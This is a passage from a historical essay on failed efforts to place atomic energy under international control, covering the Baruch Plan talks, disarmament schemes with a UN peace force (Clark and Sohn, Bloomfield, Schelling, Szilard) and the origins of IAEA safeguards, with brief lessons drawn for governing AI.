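Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the veto "strategically irrelevant" for similar reasons. They cite Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who publicly attacked Baruch's position in September 1946. Wallace argued that once a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

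In terms of the earlier deterrence calculation, Baruch was trying to raise *r*, the chance of punishment. Suppose *r* is 0.2 with the veto in place, and that without it a UN vote would win over a few hesitant governments and raise *r* to 0.25. With the same invented figures as before (0.95 for detection, 10 for the loss and 3 for the gain), the expected penalty rises from 1.9 to about 2.4. This is still below the gain, so the government builds the bomb. Removing the veto would deter it only if the vote made other governments much more willing to fight.

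Abolishing the veto might have made a difference in some cases. If a small country built an illegal plant under the protection of a permanent member, the protector could use its veto to block punishment with little risk. Without the veto, it would have to defend its client openly, perhaps with troops, and it might decide not to. Calling the veto irrelevant is therefore too strong as a general description, but it is about right for the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries everyone had in mind.

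In any case, even the United States, the strongest country in the world, could not then have inflicted the "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that Baruch promised on the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. American planners knew so little about Soviet atomic facilities that they had great difficulty choosing targets, and a general war would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe.

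### Gromyko's reply and the vote of December 1946

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made his own proposal on 19 June. The Chicago pamphlet reprints his draft treaty. States would promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a serious crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws punishing them severely. The treaty would bind all states, whether or not they belonged to the United Nations. A committee would meanwhile study methods of control and sanctions.

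The Baruch Plan and the Soviet plan both treated violations as crimes but differed on which courts should try them. Gromyko explained in July that the state where a violation occurred should punish it. A Soviet court would therefore have tried a Soviet official who built a bomb on his government's orders.

On the radio, Finletter suggested that the Soviet defence of the veto might be a first reaction or a bargaining position. Shils asked whether it was significant that Gromyko had not discussed inspection as Baruch had, and Finletter said he did not think so. Inspection later divided the two sides at least as deeply as the veto did.

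On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in separate parts". The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical matters, where agreement seemed more likely. In the autumn a scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control impossible, although its Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because he considered the available information incomplete. In October the Commission discussed making an inventory of the world's uranium and thorium. When asked whether an international body should conduct it, Gromyko replied that national control was sufficient.

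Soviet advisers saw that this position was weak. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables from Stalin's files, records that on 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, urged his superiors to give up their "passive defense", because they seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN General Assembly as a device to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might also find atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else".

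Molotov cabled Stalin on 7 November that the Americans were criticising Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council's framework. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that atomic inspection, which would be permanent, be kept separate from the temporary inspection of other arms reductions. This was a real change in the Soviet position, but control under the Security Council would have been subject to the veto.

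Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. According to Shils, the American delegation feared that the Soviet Union would tie the atomic talks to longer talks on general disarmament, and that a proposed census of armaments would expose the American stock of bombs. Baruch offered a compromise in which the veto would still apply to violations that nobody could define in advance, but not to those listed in the treaty. The French and Canadian delegates were unimpressed. The Chinese delegate said he would vote for the American resolutions if he had to, but added that a unanimous decision might be better.

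Ten members of the Commission voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch then resigned. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the Americans could not abolish the Soviet veto without Soviet consent. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the Commission.

### Foreign managers and the Soviet plan of June 1947

In February 1947 Gromyko appeared to accept a large part of the American scheme. He proposed amendments under which an international body would inspect, supervise and manage all existing plants as soon as the treaty took effect. He also agreed that the body could take some decisions by majority vote. Most of those plants, however, were American. Then on 5 March he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Shils thought new instructions had probably arrived from Moscow.

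The Soviet Union had practical reasons for objecting. Foreign managers could learn where its industry was strong and where it was vulnerable. They would also control a possible source of electricity on behalf of an organisation whose members usually voted against the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Skobeltsyn's prediction that any international controlling body would in reality probably be American.

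The majority tried to meet some of these fears in its second report, in September 1947. The agency would own atomic material as a trustee for the member states, and the treaty would fix how plants and stocks were distributed among countries, so the agency could not favour any of them. The report also limited aerial surveys and set out when inspectors would need a warrant. Shils considered this the majority's most serious attempt to take account of Soviet concerns. But the plan still put foreigners in charge of every dangerous plant, and this time the Soviet Union voted against the report.

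The Soviet Union presented a full plan of its own on 11 June 1947. States would keep their plants, and an international commission would check their accounts and send inspectors periodically. The commission could investigate suspicious cases but would have to refer violations to the Security Council. This was close to the arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected. When the British questioned him, Gromyko explained that "periodic" did not mean at fixed intervals, and that the commission could open a special investigation if the accounts did not match the fuel or if its inspectors reported something suspicious.

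Shils pointed out that the inspectors would normally visit only plants that governments had declared, so it was hard to see how they would come to suspect a hidden one. The accounts could not rule out diversion either, because some material always goes missing in processing. If a country made 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent, an honest operator's books could be out by 10 kilograms, more than the 6 or so in the Nagasaki bomb.

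In August Gromyko showed interest in quotas limiting each country's atomic activity. Shils thought the Commission should have explored this, even though it might have led nowhere. A draft Soviet directive from November 1948, in the Wilson Center collection, suggests his doubt was justified, since it instructed the delegation to treat quotas as useless unless states first prohibited atomic weapons.

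The Commission's members re-examined the Soviet plan in early 1948 but still agreed on only two principles, that some international body should control atomic energy and that states should not have atomic bombs. In May the Commission reported an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. That autumn the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 and asked the Commission to continue, but the later talks achieved nothing.

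### Whether to begin with control or with the bombs

Much of this argument was about whether disarmament or control should come first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once control was working and the penalties were in place. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty to destroy the bombs first, and as late as 1948 Gromyko refused to make that treaty depend on one for control.

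Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its advantage with no assurance that anyone would then accept inspectors. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to open up first. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

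The majority plan made the Soviet position worse by letting the Commission decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. Ten of the Commission's twelve members had supported the American plan, and they would in effect have decided when the United States had to give up its bombs.

The two sides could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. The dangerous part is the plutonium or uranium, which a government can put into a new bomb after scrapping the old casing. The majority wanted to dismantle the weapons and use this material as fuel. A Soviet amendment in 1947 called for destroying finished and unfinished weapons but did not provide for the material inside them, although the Soviet delegates agreed that it should be saved.

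Shils thought the Americans had made a serious mistake by never proposing a compressed timetable in which other countries would come under control as the United States gave up its bombs. Such a proposal might have shown whether the Soviet government was willing to bargain, but the exchange would have been hard to balance. If the United States had surrendered one bomb for each Soviet district that inspectors surveyed, it would soon have revealed how few bombs it had. If the agreement then collapsed, the Americans could have made more bombs, but the inspectors would still have known where the Soviet plants were.

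Zaidi and Dafoe describe a general form of this problem. Inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal what the rival should attack. In 1946 the United States wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and any system that could reliably detect a Soviet programme would have exposed it to a preventive strike.

### Explanations of the failure

Some forty years later, Gromyko blamed the intentions of both governments. He said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Wilson Center adds that Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and regards Soviet diplomacy as an attempt to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. The cables are consistent with this, but most of them cover only the last three months of 1946 and deal with the wording of proposals,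 so they do not prove that Stalin would have rejected every possible bargain.

Shils, writing before the Soviet test, thought that the Soviet leaders had failed to understand the bomb. He suggested that they distrusted the American press, that they wondered why a capitalist country would offer to give up a weapon if it was really so powerful, and that their diplomats were afraid to send them unwelcome news. The crash programme counts against the idea that they underestimated the bomb, since Stalin would hardly have spent so much on a weapon he thought unimportant. Shils was more perceptive about how little freedom Soviet diplomats had, since even Molotov asked for Stalin's approval before adding a single point to a proposal.

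Shils also blamed the American delegation. He thought the demand to abolish the veto was unimportant in principle and unwise in practice, and he suspected that Baruch had wanted to put his own stamp on a plan he had largely taken from others. A Soviet concession on the veto would also have helped persuade the Senate to ratify the treaty. As hopes of agreement faded, the demand became a way to make the Soviet Union look bad in public. Zaidi and Dafoe are harsher. They conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda.

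American officials disagreed about the veto. But a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, says they considered no concessions on the overall plan, because they saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while the United States was rapidly demobilising its own. Shils wanted the Americans to drop their demand about the veto so that they could be sure they had tried everything, but he conceded that this might not have changed the Soviet refusal. The talks of 1947 support his doubt, because by then the delegates were arguing mostly about managers and inspectors and were no closer to agreement.

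Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even if one of the obstacles had been absent, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved it. They think it might have succeeded in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and been replaced by more accommodating successors, or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal in both atomic and conventional forces. They also warn that a single case cannot show that such agreements always fail.

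Finletter's argument suggests another explanation, that Baruch asked for either too much or too little. A system that only warned of violations would have left the veto alone, while one that made punishment certain would have required states to give up their armies as well. But the Soviet government would not accept foreign managers in its atomic plants, so it was even less likely to disband the Red Army and accept a foreign police force.

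### Lessons for other powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these talks because they expect governments to face similar choices about other technologies, including artificial intelligence. They think that a frightening invention and a sense of political crisis can turn proposals that would normally seem naive into official policy. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. But the offer's supporters had very different reasons, and some, including Baruch, would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise.

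Zaidi and Dafoe also found that domestic politics and improvisation shaped policy more than strategy did. Truman chose Baruch largely to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it. The atomic scientists, the best-informed supporters of international control, spent much of 1946 lobbying over who should run atomic energy within the United States, so they had less time to examine the international plan.

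The comparison with AI has limits, several of which Zaidi and Dafoe point out. Private companies develop most AI, and it is already in wide commercial use, whereas governments owned the few atomic plants of the 1940s. They also expect AI to be harder to verify. A country gains much less from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being useful. This could make the order of concessions even harder to settle. In 1946 American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last, but they knew that other countries could eventually build a bomb. A government that expected to stay ahead in AI indefinitely would have less reason to trade its lead for international control.

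## Plans for a disarmed world policed by the United Nations

In 1949 the United World Federalists had about 45,000 members in 720 local chapters, but their influence soon collapsed. Yoder argues in *The United World Federalists* that they lost their purpose when they answered nationalist attacks by presenting the United Nations as a useful weapon against the Soviet Union. The Harvard Crimson (1955) remarked that even supporters of a true world government readily admitted it was a long way off.

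Six years later, the American government proposed that every country disband its armed forces and that a UN force keep the peace. The idea had once been popular. Yoder cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52 per cent of Americans favoured abolishing national forces and leaving peacekeeping to an international police force, and 24 per cent opposed it. The new plans reflected the main criticism made in the 1940s, that the United Nations had to borrow soldiers from its members.

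### Clark and Sohn's revised Charter

Grenville Clark, who had helped call the Dublin conference of 1945, believed that countries would never disarm without a limited world government to protect them. He and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. They published the result in 1958 as *World Peace Through World Law* and revised it in 1960.

Under their plan, all countries would disarm together over twelve years. After two years of preparation, they would cut their forces by a tenth each year until they had only police. The General Assembly would have binding powers over disarmament, and each country's votes there would depend roughly on its population. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have thirty representatives each, and the smallest countries one. China would have thirty times as many votes as Luxembourg, though it had about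 two thousand times as many people. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council.

The UN Peace Force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time soldiers, plus a reserve. They would volunteer as individuals, and the United Nations would pay them out of its own tax revenue, so no government could recall a contingent or stop its pay. No country could supply more than three per cent of the force. In a force of 500,000, at most 15,000 soldiers would be American, so it could still operate if they refused to fight the United States.

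Clark and Sohn did not let the Peace Force keep nuclear weapons. A separate UN Nuclear Energy Authority would hold a small stock, which the General Assembly could release only if someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. Sohn also suggested bases on islands such as Iceland, Malta, Cyprus and Ceylon, which the force could easily defend. It is a little odd that a force meant to be stronger than any possible enemy would need defensible bases.

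### The programmes of 1961

In September 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed at the United Nations that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. The Americans did not want to seem less peaceful, but insisted that some international body would have to keep order afterwards. In February 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter called for disarmament to the point where no nation or group of nations could effectively oppose the enforcement of international law.

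On 20 September 1961, John McCloy for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of principles for negotiating general and complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and would provide men for a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in balanced stages, and inspectors would have access without a veto to every place they needed to check. The UN General Assembly welcomed the principles that December.

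The two governments had agreed on this much by leaving out whether inspectors could verify the forces a country still had as well as the weapons it destroyed. McCloy wanted this, but Zorin replied that it would be control over armaments instead of control over disarmament, and would amount to espionage. Both men had a point. An inspector who watches a country burn 100 bombers learns little unless he knows whether it started with 200 or 300. But counting the remaining bombers would also reveal targets, as inspecting atomic plants would have done in 1946.

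President Kennedy presented the American programme to the UN General Assembly five days later. The State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) sets it out in three stages. In the first, states would stop making nuclear material for weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 2.1 million men. In the second, states would make further large cuts and set up a permanent UN Peace Force. In the third, they would keep only the forces they needed for internal order, and "no state would have the military power to challenge" the Peace Force. An International Disarmament Organization would verify each stage and decide when the next could begin.

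The programme said that the Peace Force would carry "agreed types" of arms, but not how large it would be, who would command it or whether it would have nuclear weapons. States were also to agree on strengthening the structure and authority of the United Nations, but the programme did not mention the veto in the Security Council. If the veto still applied, any of the five permanent members could have blocked the Peace Force, the strongest force in the world, from acting against that member.

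The middle of the process would also have been dangerous. If the Peace Force was to have 500,000 soldiers, the American and Soviet armies would each have had to shrink by about three quarters from their first-stage ceiling before the force was as large as either one. Until then, each great power could have relied only on its own shrinking military to check the other. The programme required that disarmament not harm any state's security at any point, which would have been very hard to achieve during this period.

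### Bloomfield calls it a world government

The State Department had meanwhile commissioned a study of what such a world would look like. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had served on the department's disarmament staff, wrote *A world effectively controlled by the United Nations*, a 38-page paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses dated March 1962. Jasper's *Global Tyranny...Step By Step*, a polemic against the United Nations, reproduces long passages from it.

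Bloomfield reasoned from the word "controlled" that an organisation could control the world effectively only if it had every country as a member and "a relative monopoly of physical force". National disarmament was therefore a precondition, and states would have to transfer the most vital part of their sovereignty to a body above them. He called this body a world government "unblushingly", to avoid euphemisms. His term was more accurate than the official programme's description of a world of independent states, because a state that cannot resist the central army is independent only in matters the centre leaves to it.

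In Bloomfield's model, the government would have three branches, taxing powers and a court whose jurisdiction states could not refuse. Nations would keep all other powers. The government's force would be 500,000 men, recruited individually and wearing a UN uniform. Bloomfield, unlike Clark and Sohn, gave this force its own nuclear weapons. It would have 60 to 100 missiles, some on mobile land launchers and some under the sea, with an average yield of one megaton, roughly seventy times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

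Bloomfield was working out what it would take to carry out his government's declared policy. Jasper treats the study as a plot to surrender the United States to the United Nations. That is hard to reconcile with the text he quotes, in which Bloomfield calls the notion of a UN-controlled world "today a fantastic one", or with the subtitle, which describes the paper as a preliminary survey of one form of stable military environment.

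He considered two ways it might happen. International institutions could grow gradually as countries became used to cooperating, which would take a very long time. Or a grave crisis, a war or a series of severe shocks could suddenly change national attitudes. He also suspected that the West would lose much of its interest in world government if the communist threat faded. The rivalry that made such a government seem necessary also prevented it, so a catastrophe was the more likely route. But a catastrophe could just as well leave one country strong enough to rule the others, and survivors who blamed each other for it would be poor candidates for a federation.

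### A country rearms in secret

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied threats and bargaining, doubted that disarmament would do away with deterrence. In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1962, he argued that people would still know how to make weapons and that countries at war would rearm as they fought. The safety of a disarmed world would depend on whether a country could gain a decisive lead by rearming first. That would depend on how quickly its rivals could catch up and whether their factories and laboratories would survive an attack.

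A UN force might remove this danger by stopping the first country that rearmed. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling examined how it could do so against a large industrial power. He warned that nobody should expect an ideal strategy, since finding one was hard enough for the United States or the Soviet Union in the existing world.

Suppose, for example, that a country the size of the Soviet Union signs the treaty and disbands its army, and ten years later inspectors find that it has hidden twenty bombs and is making more. The UN force could occupy the country, defeat it with conventional weapons, or threaten it with nuclear ones.

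Occupation would be the most thorough, because soldiers in the laboratories and ministries could prevent the country from starting again, but it would take a great many of them. At the end of 1945, the United States had more than 350,000 troops occupying Japan, a country of about 72 million people that had already surrendered. At the same ratio, occupying the Soviet Union of 1959, with 209 million people, would have taken about a million troops, twice Bloomfield's entire force. The troops would also have had to fight their way in. In *On Disarmament*, the physicist Szilard (1961) expected a great power's internal security forces, reinforced by militia, to be able to repel any army armed with machine guns, and they would presumably put up some resistance to a better-equipped one.

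The UN force could instead invade only to destroy the bomb plants. It would need fewer soldiers but would have to move fast, before the country's factories switched from making tractors to making tanks. After it left, the country would still have its engineers and might still have some bombs. An invading army is also a good target for a nuclear weapon, because it has to pass through a few ports and airfields. With twenty bombs, the country might deter the UN force from attacking.

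Schelling also considered stationing the force inside the large industrial countries instead of on remote islands. Units near the factories and airfields could seize them within hours. But the units would be surrounded by the people they were meant to restrain, who could cut off their supplies or take them hostage. The UN guards in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have been in the same position.

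The force's remaining option would be nuclear weapons. It could give the government a week to hand over the bombs and threaten to destroy a city if it refused. The government might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would mean killing the innocent along with the guilty, as Oppenheimer had objected in 1946. The government could also threaten to retaliate. The UN force would have no cities to attack, but for each city the government lost, it could promise to destroy one in the countries whose delegates had voted for the attack. The world would then be back to nuclear deterrence, with the United Nations as one of the nuclear powers.

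The force would do better if it acted before the first bombs were finished, or against a weak country, since even a few divisions could defeat a state with only a police force. It would have more difficulty against a great power that had already hidden some weapons, which was the case people had wanted an irresistible force to handle.

Szilard had reached a similar conclusion a year before. He thought it would be physically, economically and politically impossible to create a force able to overcome any nation unless the force had atomic bombs. If it had them, he saw "no politically acceptable solution" to the question of who should control it.

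### Who gives the order

Schelling wrote that the force would need some sort of parliament or diplomatic body at the top and some executive under it, but that it was unclear how much freedom the generals would have. He joked that a distrustful political authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate had done during Hannibal's invasion.

Precautions against misuse also slow the force down. Under Clark and Sohn's plan, a commander who needed a nuclear weapon would first have to persuade the General Assembly that a nuclear attack was imminent, and then obtain the weapon from another agency. Meanwhile, the violator could disperse its bombs and bargain with hesitant delegates. Letting the commander fire on his own judgment would make the force much more frightening to violators and to everyone else.

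Governments could try to save time by fixing the response in advance. For example, the treaty might require an attack within three days of a report that a country had illegal bombs. This resembles the automatic punishments that Baruch proposed, and it would make the decision to go to war depend heavily on the inspectors. A mistaken report could start a war, and a government that wanted to avoid one would have a strong reason to bribe or frighten the inspectors.

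The soldiers' national loyalties could also weaken the force. Schelling referred to an essay on this subject by Henry Dicks, which the same journal published alongside his own. An American officer ordered to attack Chicago might refuse, warn the city, or take his unit over to the other side. The three per cent limit would reduce the damage, but it would not help much if Americans made up a large share of the pilots and missile technicians, as they might in a force that needed the skills of a few rich countries. Commanders could keep officers away from operations against their own countries, but hardly in secret. The sudden removal of every Russian from the missile crews would warn the Soviet government that an attack was coming.

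Soldiers loyal only to the force might instead help its commander seize power, as in Heinlein's story. Clark and Sohn hoped to prevent this by having a separate agency hold the nuclear weapons. But that agency would need guards, and if they came from the Peace Force, its commander could order them to open the depot. If the agency had its own guards, they would have to be strong enough to hold off an army of several hundred thousand men.

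Countries could also insist on a small force, or keep enough troops and weapons to resist it. A force of 500,000 could not occupy a world of three billion people, but the missiles in Bloomfield's plan could have destroyed the largest cities of any country. Someone who seized control of the force could therefore threaten governments without occupying their countries. A great power would be safe from the force only if it could survive a fight with it, but then it could also defy an order to give up its bombs. Nobody found a size for the force that avoided both dangers, and there may not be one.

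### Szilard's agreement without an enforcer

Leo Szilard thought it was a mistake to look for an irresistible force. He wrote his paper for the 1961 Pugwash conference in Stowe, Vermont, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms. He argued that because the United States, the Soviet Union and China could each withdraw from any disarmament treaty, each would have to keep convincing the other two that it was not cheating. Otherwise they would leave, and it would lose the benefits of disarmament.

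On this view, the treaty did not need to list the inspections that the three powers had to accept, only to recognise that any of them could halt or reverse disarmament if it was not satisfied. Each country could choose its own way of reassuring the others. Szilard did not believe that any number of foreign inspectors could find bombs hidden in the Soviet Union, so he wanted citizens to report violations to an international commission. He discussed this with Khrushchev in October 1960 and came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it.

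He worried that people would stop looking for hidden weapons if they never found any, so he designed a game for the United States. The government would appoint committees of three to seven men, each of which would hide a real bomb or rocket. The members could lie, cheat and threaten people to keep it hidden, and would receive a bonus equal to their salaries for every year they succeeded. The government would deposit a description of each hiding place with the commission in a sealed envelope, mixed with envelopes that contained blank paper. Citizens would earn a large reward for finding a bomb. Any bomb that no envelope described would be an illegal one.

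Other countries could open a random sample of envelopes to estimate how many bombs were still hidden. Suppose there are 1,000 envelopes, and five of the fifty opened describe a bomb. That suggests about 100 hidden bombs, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be half or twice that. If citizens find about 100 a year and the government keeps replacing them, a bomb stays hidden for about a year on average. A government with twenty illegal bombs, each in a separate place, would then have about an 80 per cent chance of having at least one found within a month.

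Szilard claimed that illegal bombs would be just as likely to turn up as those in the game. This is doubtful, because a government that was really cheating could use its most trusted troops, put all twenty bombs in one guarded tunnel and shoot informers. He acknowledged that he had not settled whether the Soviet Union could make it safe for its citizens to report a violation. But he thought a few hidden bombs would matter less than the aircraft and rockets to deliver them, which were harder to conceal. He suggested putting three inspectors on every commercial flight that could carry a bomb across an ocean.

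In the earlier calculation, a violator is deterred if *d* × *r* × *L* is greater than *G*. In Szilard's plan, the other powers punish a violator by leaving the treaty. They need no vote or army to do that, so *r*, the chance of punishment, could be close to 1, and *L* is whatever the violator loses when disarmament ends. With *d* at 0.95 and *G* at 3, as before, a country that values disarmament at more than about 3.2 will comply. If it expects to gain 9 from a violation, it must value disarmament at more than about 9.5 to comply.

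Szilard accepted this limit. He thought restraint might be enough where a great power had a minor or even a substantial interest at stake, but that nothing might hold it back if its existence was in danger. Schelling's point about rearmament adds a further difficulty. If the other powers leave the treaty when they discover a secret programme, they start rearming behind the violator, so their leaving does little to punish it if its lead is decisive.

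Szilard did want police for smaller countries. Each troubled region would have its own force, armed with nothing heavier than light tanks, under a commission of five to seven nations from outside the region. Canada, Australia, Uruguay, Denmark and Austria might supervise Central America, for example. The great powers would have to approve the members of each commission, and he expected them to trade approvals. To discourage abuse, he would let governments and citizens move part of their dues from one commission to another, so that a well-behaved commission received 120 per cent of its costs and an unpopular one only 80 per cent. He admitted that the system would favour peace over justice where the two conflicted. It would also have left the great powers above the law, as the UN Charter does.

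Szilard's only international restraint on citizens of the great powers was a World Peace Court, which could try individuals for crimes such as advocating an illegal invasion. The court could not arrest an American whom the American police protected, so he proposed that it sentence people to death if they refused to appear. Anyone could then lawfully kill them, and the court would employ 500 to 1,000 marshals to attempt it. He expected few executions but thought officials would dislike needing a bodyguard for the rest of their lives. The proposal avoids sending an army to arrest one man, but it would legalise political assassination, and a government whose ministers were being hunted might well regard that as an act of war.

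### From disarmament to arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted disarmament treaties to an eighteen-nation conference in Geneva in 1962, but neither was close to accepting the other's. They still disagreed about inspecting the forces that states kept and about the peace force. The Soviet Union wanted to place the peace force under commanders from the Western, communist and neutral countries, who would all have to agree. Szilard had predicted that Russia would not accept a world police force commanded by the UN Secretary-General, and that within a few years America might not either.

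The UN operation in the Congo had made this worse. The United Nations sent troops there in July 1960, eventually almost 20,000, and they became involved in ending the secession of Katanga province. Jasper quotes a newspaper correspondent who described UN jets attacking the post office and radio station in the provincial capital in December 1961. The secession lasted until January 1963, partly because the Security Council was slow to authorise force. The Soviet Union, which accused the Secretary-General of serving the West, refused to pay for the operation, as did France. After such trouble over one province, the United Nations was unlikely to get agreement on policing a great power.

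Experts were also losing interest in total disarmament. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) had already described a widespread shift towards treating deterrence as the basis of security and trying to improve it. Under this approach, each side should keep weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither would gain by striking first. Schuster (1962), of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, called disarmament a special, limiting and perhaps ideal case of arms control. Arms control was a far smaller task than total disarmament, because the two powers could restrict particular weapons without deciding who would govern them afterwards. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they agreed on a direct communications link and a ban on all but underground nuclear tests.

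In the United States, the programme mainly helped its opponents. When the government ran out of copies of *Freedom From War*, American Opinion, the publishing arm of the anti-communist John Birch Society, reprinted the pamphlet and sold it at seven copies for a dollar as evidence of what the government intended.

General and complete disarmament remains an official goal, since the parties to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to pursue negotiations on it. Schelling's problem, that rivals would race to rearm in a crisis, has also returned whenever people have proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that a small number of nuclear weapons is not much use for defeating armies, and that great powers that had agreed to disarm would already have accepted this, so they would be less tempted to rearm and less alarmed if a rival did. But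 the Center also assumes that these powers would have set up a much stronger enforcement system than the present Security Council, one able to respond quickly with conventional forces. The governments of 1961 made the same assumption, and they never agreed on who would command those forces.

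## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection without a monopoly

The atomic agency that governments created in the 1950s was much weaker than the one the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had designed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, has no soldiers, owns very little nuclear material and cannot stop a country from building a reactor or an enrichment plant. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and sends inspectors to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. The consultants had seen no prospect of security if countries ran their own plants under foreign inspection, yet some people who want to control AI now take this agency as their model.

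### A bank with few deposits

International ownership became impractical once both great powers had bombs. Freeman and Yaker (1958), in *Disarmament and Atomic Control*, blamed the arms race, the stockpiles and mutual distrust. There was also no technical means of checking how much bomb material a country had already made. If an estimate of ten years of production was off by a few per cent, enough material for dozens of bombs could go uncounted.

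Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, proposed a smaller plan. Nuclear powers would give some of their weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new agency, which would distribute them for medicine, farming and other peaceful uses, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The powers could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, and nobody could use the material held by the agency in a bomb.

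Equal deposits of fissile material would have hurt the weaker side more. If the United States had enough for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union enough for 100, and each gave up enough for 50, the Americans would lose a twentieth of their stock and the Soviets half of theirs.

The agency's founding Statute (IAEA 1956) took effect on 29 July 1957. It requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. Article IX still provides for a bank of nuclear material. The agency was to build stores and laboratories for the material it received and avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region, much as the consultants of 1946 had wanted to spread out the plants they proposed.

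Hardly any countries used the bank. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium 235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The American offer was less than one per cent of the highly enriched uranium the country eventually made for weapons. Countries that wanted reactor fuel could also get it directly from the United States, which negotiated 41 bilateral agreements between 1954 and 1957. Freeman and Yaker note that these agreements covered only low-grade material and gave the United States any plutonium the reactors produced. Direct deals let suppliers choose their customers and take the credit, so neither suppliers nor buyers had much reason to go through the agency. In 2019 the agency opened a small bank in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off, with enough low-enriched uranium to fuel one large power reactor.

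This trade in reactors and training also helped some countries towards the bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful explosion, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. Canada had supplied the reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, but no agency inspectors checked that India kept it.

### What inspectors count

A country under full safeguards gives the agency a list of all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. It then keeps accounts, reports changes and provides the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, take samples, and leave cameras and seals behind so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

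If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 250, it should have 450 left. If inspectors find only 447, the three-kilogram difference may be a theft or a weighing error. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium 235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement error is well below that amount in a small plant, but in a large one it can exceed it, as with the accounts in the Soviet plan of 1947, so inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and seals.

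Inspectors cannot find an undeclared plant by checking a government's nuclear accounts. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and requires governments that sign it to report more of their nuclear activities.

If a country breaks its agreement, the case goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides by vote, and no member has a veto. It can find the country in non-compliance, cut off the agency's assistance and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Corbett correctly expected in 1946 that a technical body could inspect without being subject to the veto. But only the Council can order binding sanctions or military action, and the veto still applies there.

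### The bargain of 1968

At first the agency inspected only the plants and material that governments had agreed to put under its safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force from 1970, gave it far more to inspect. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, now the permanent members of the Security Council. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they may develop peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament. About 190 states have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

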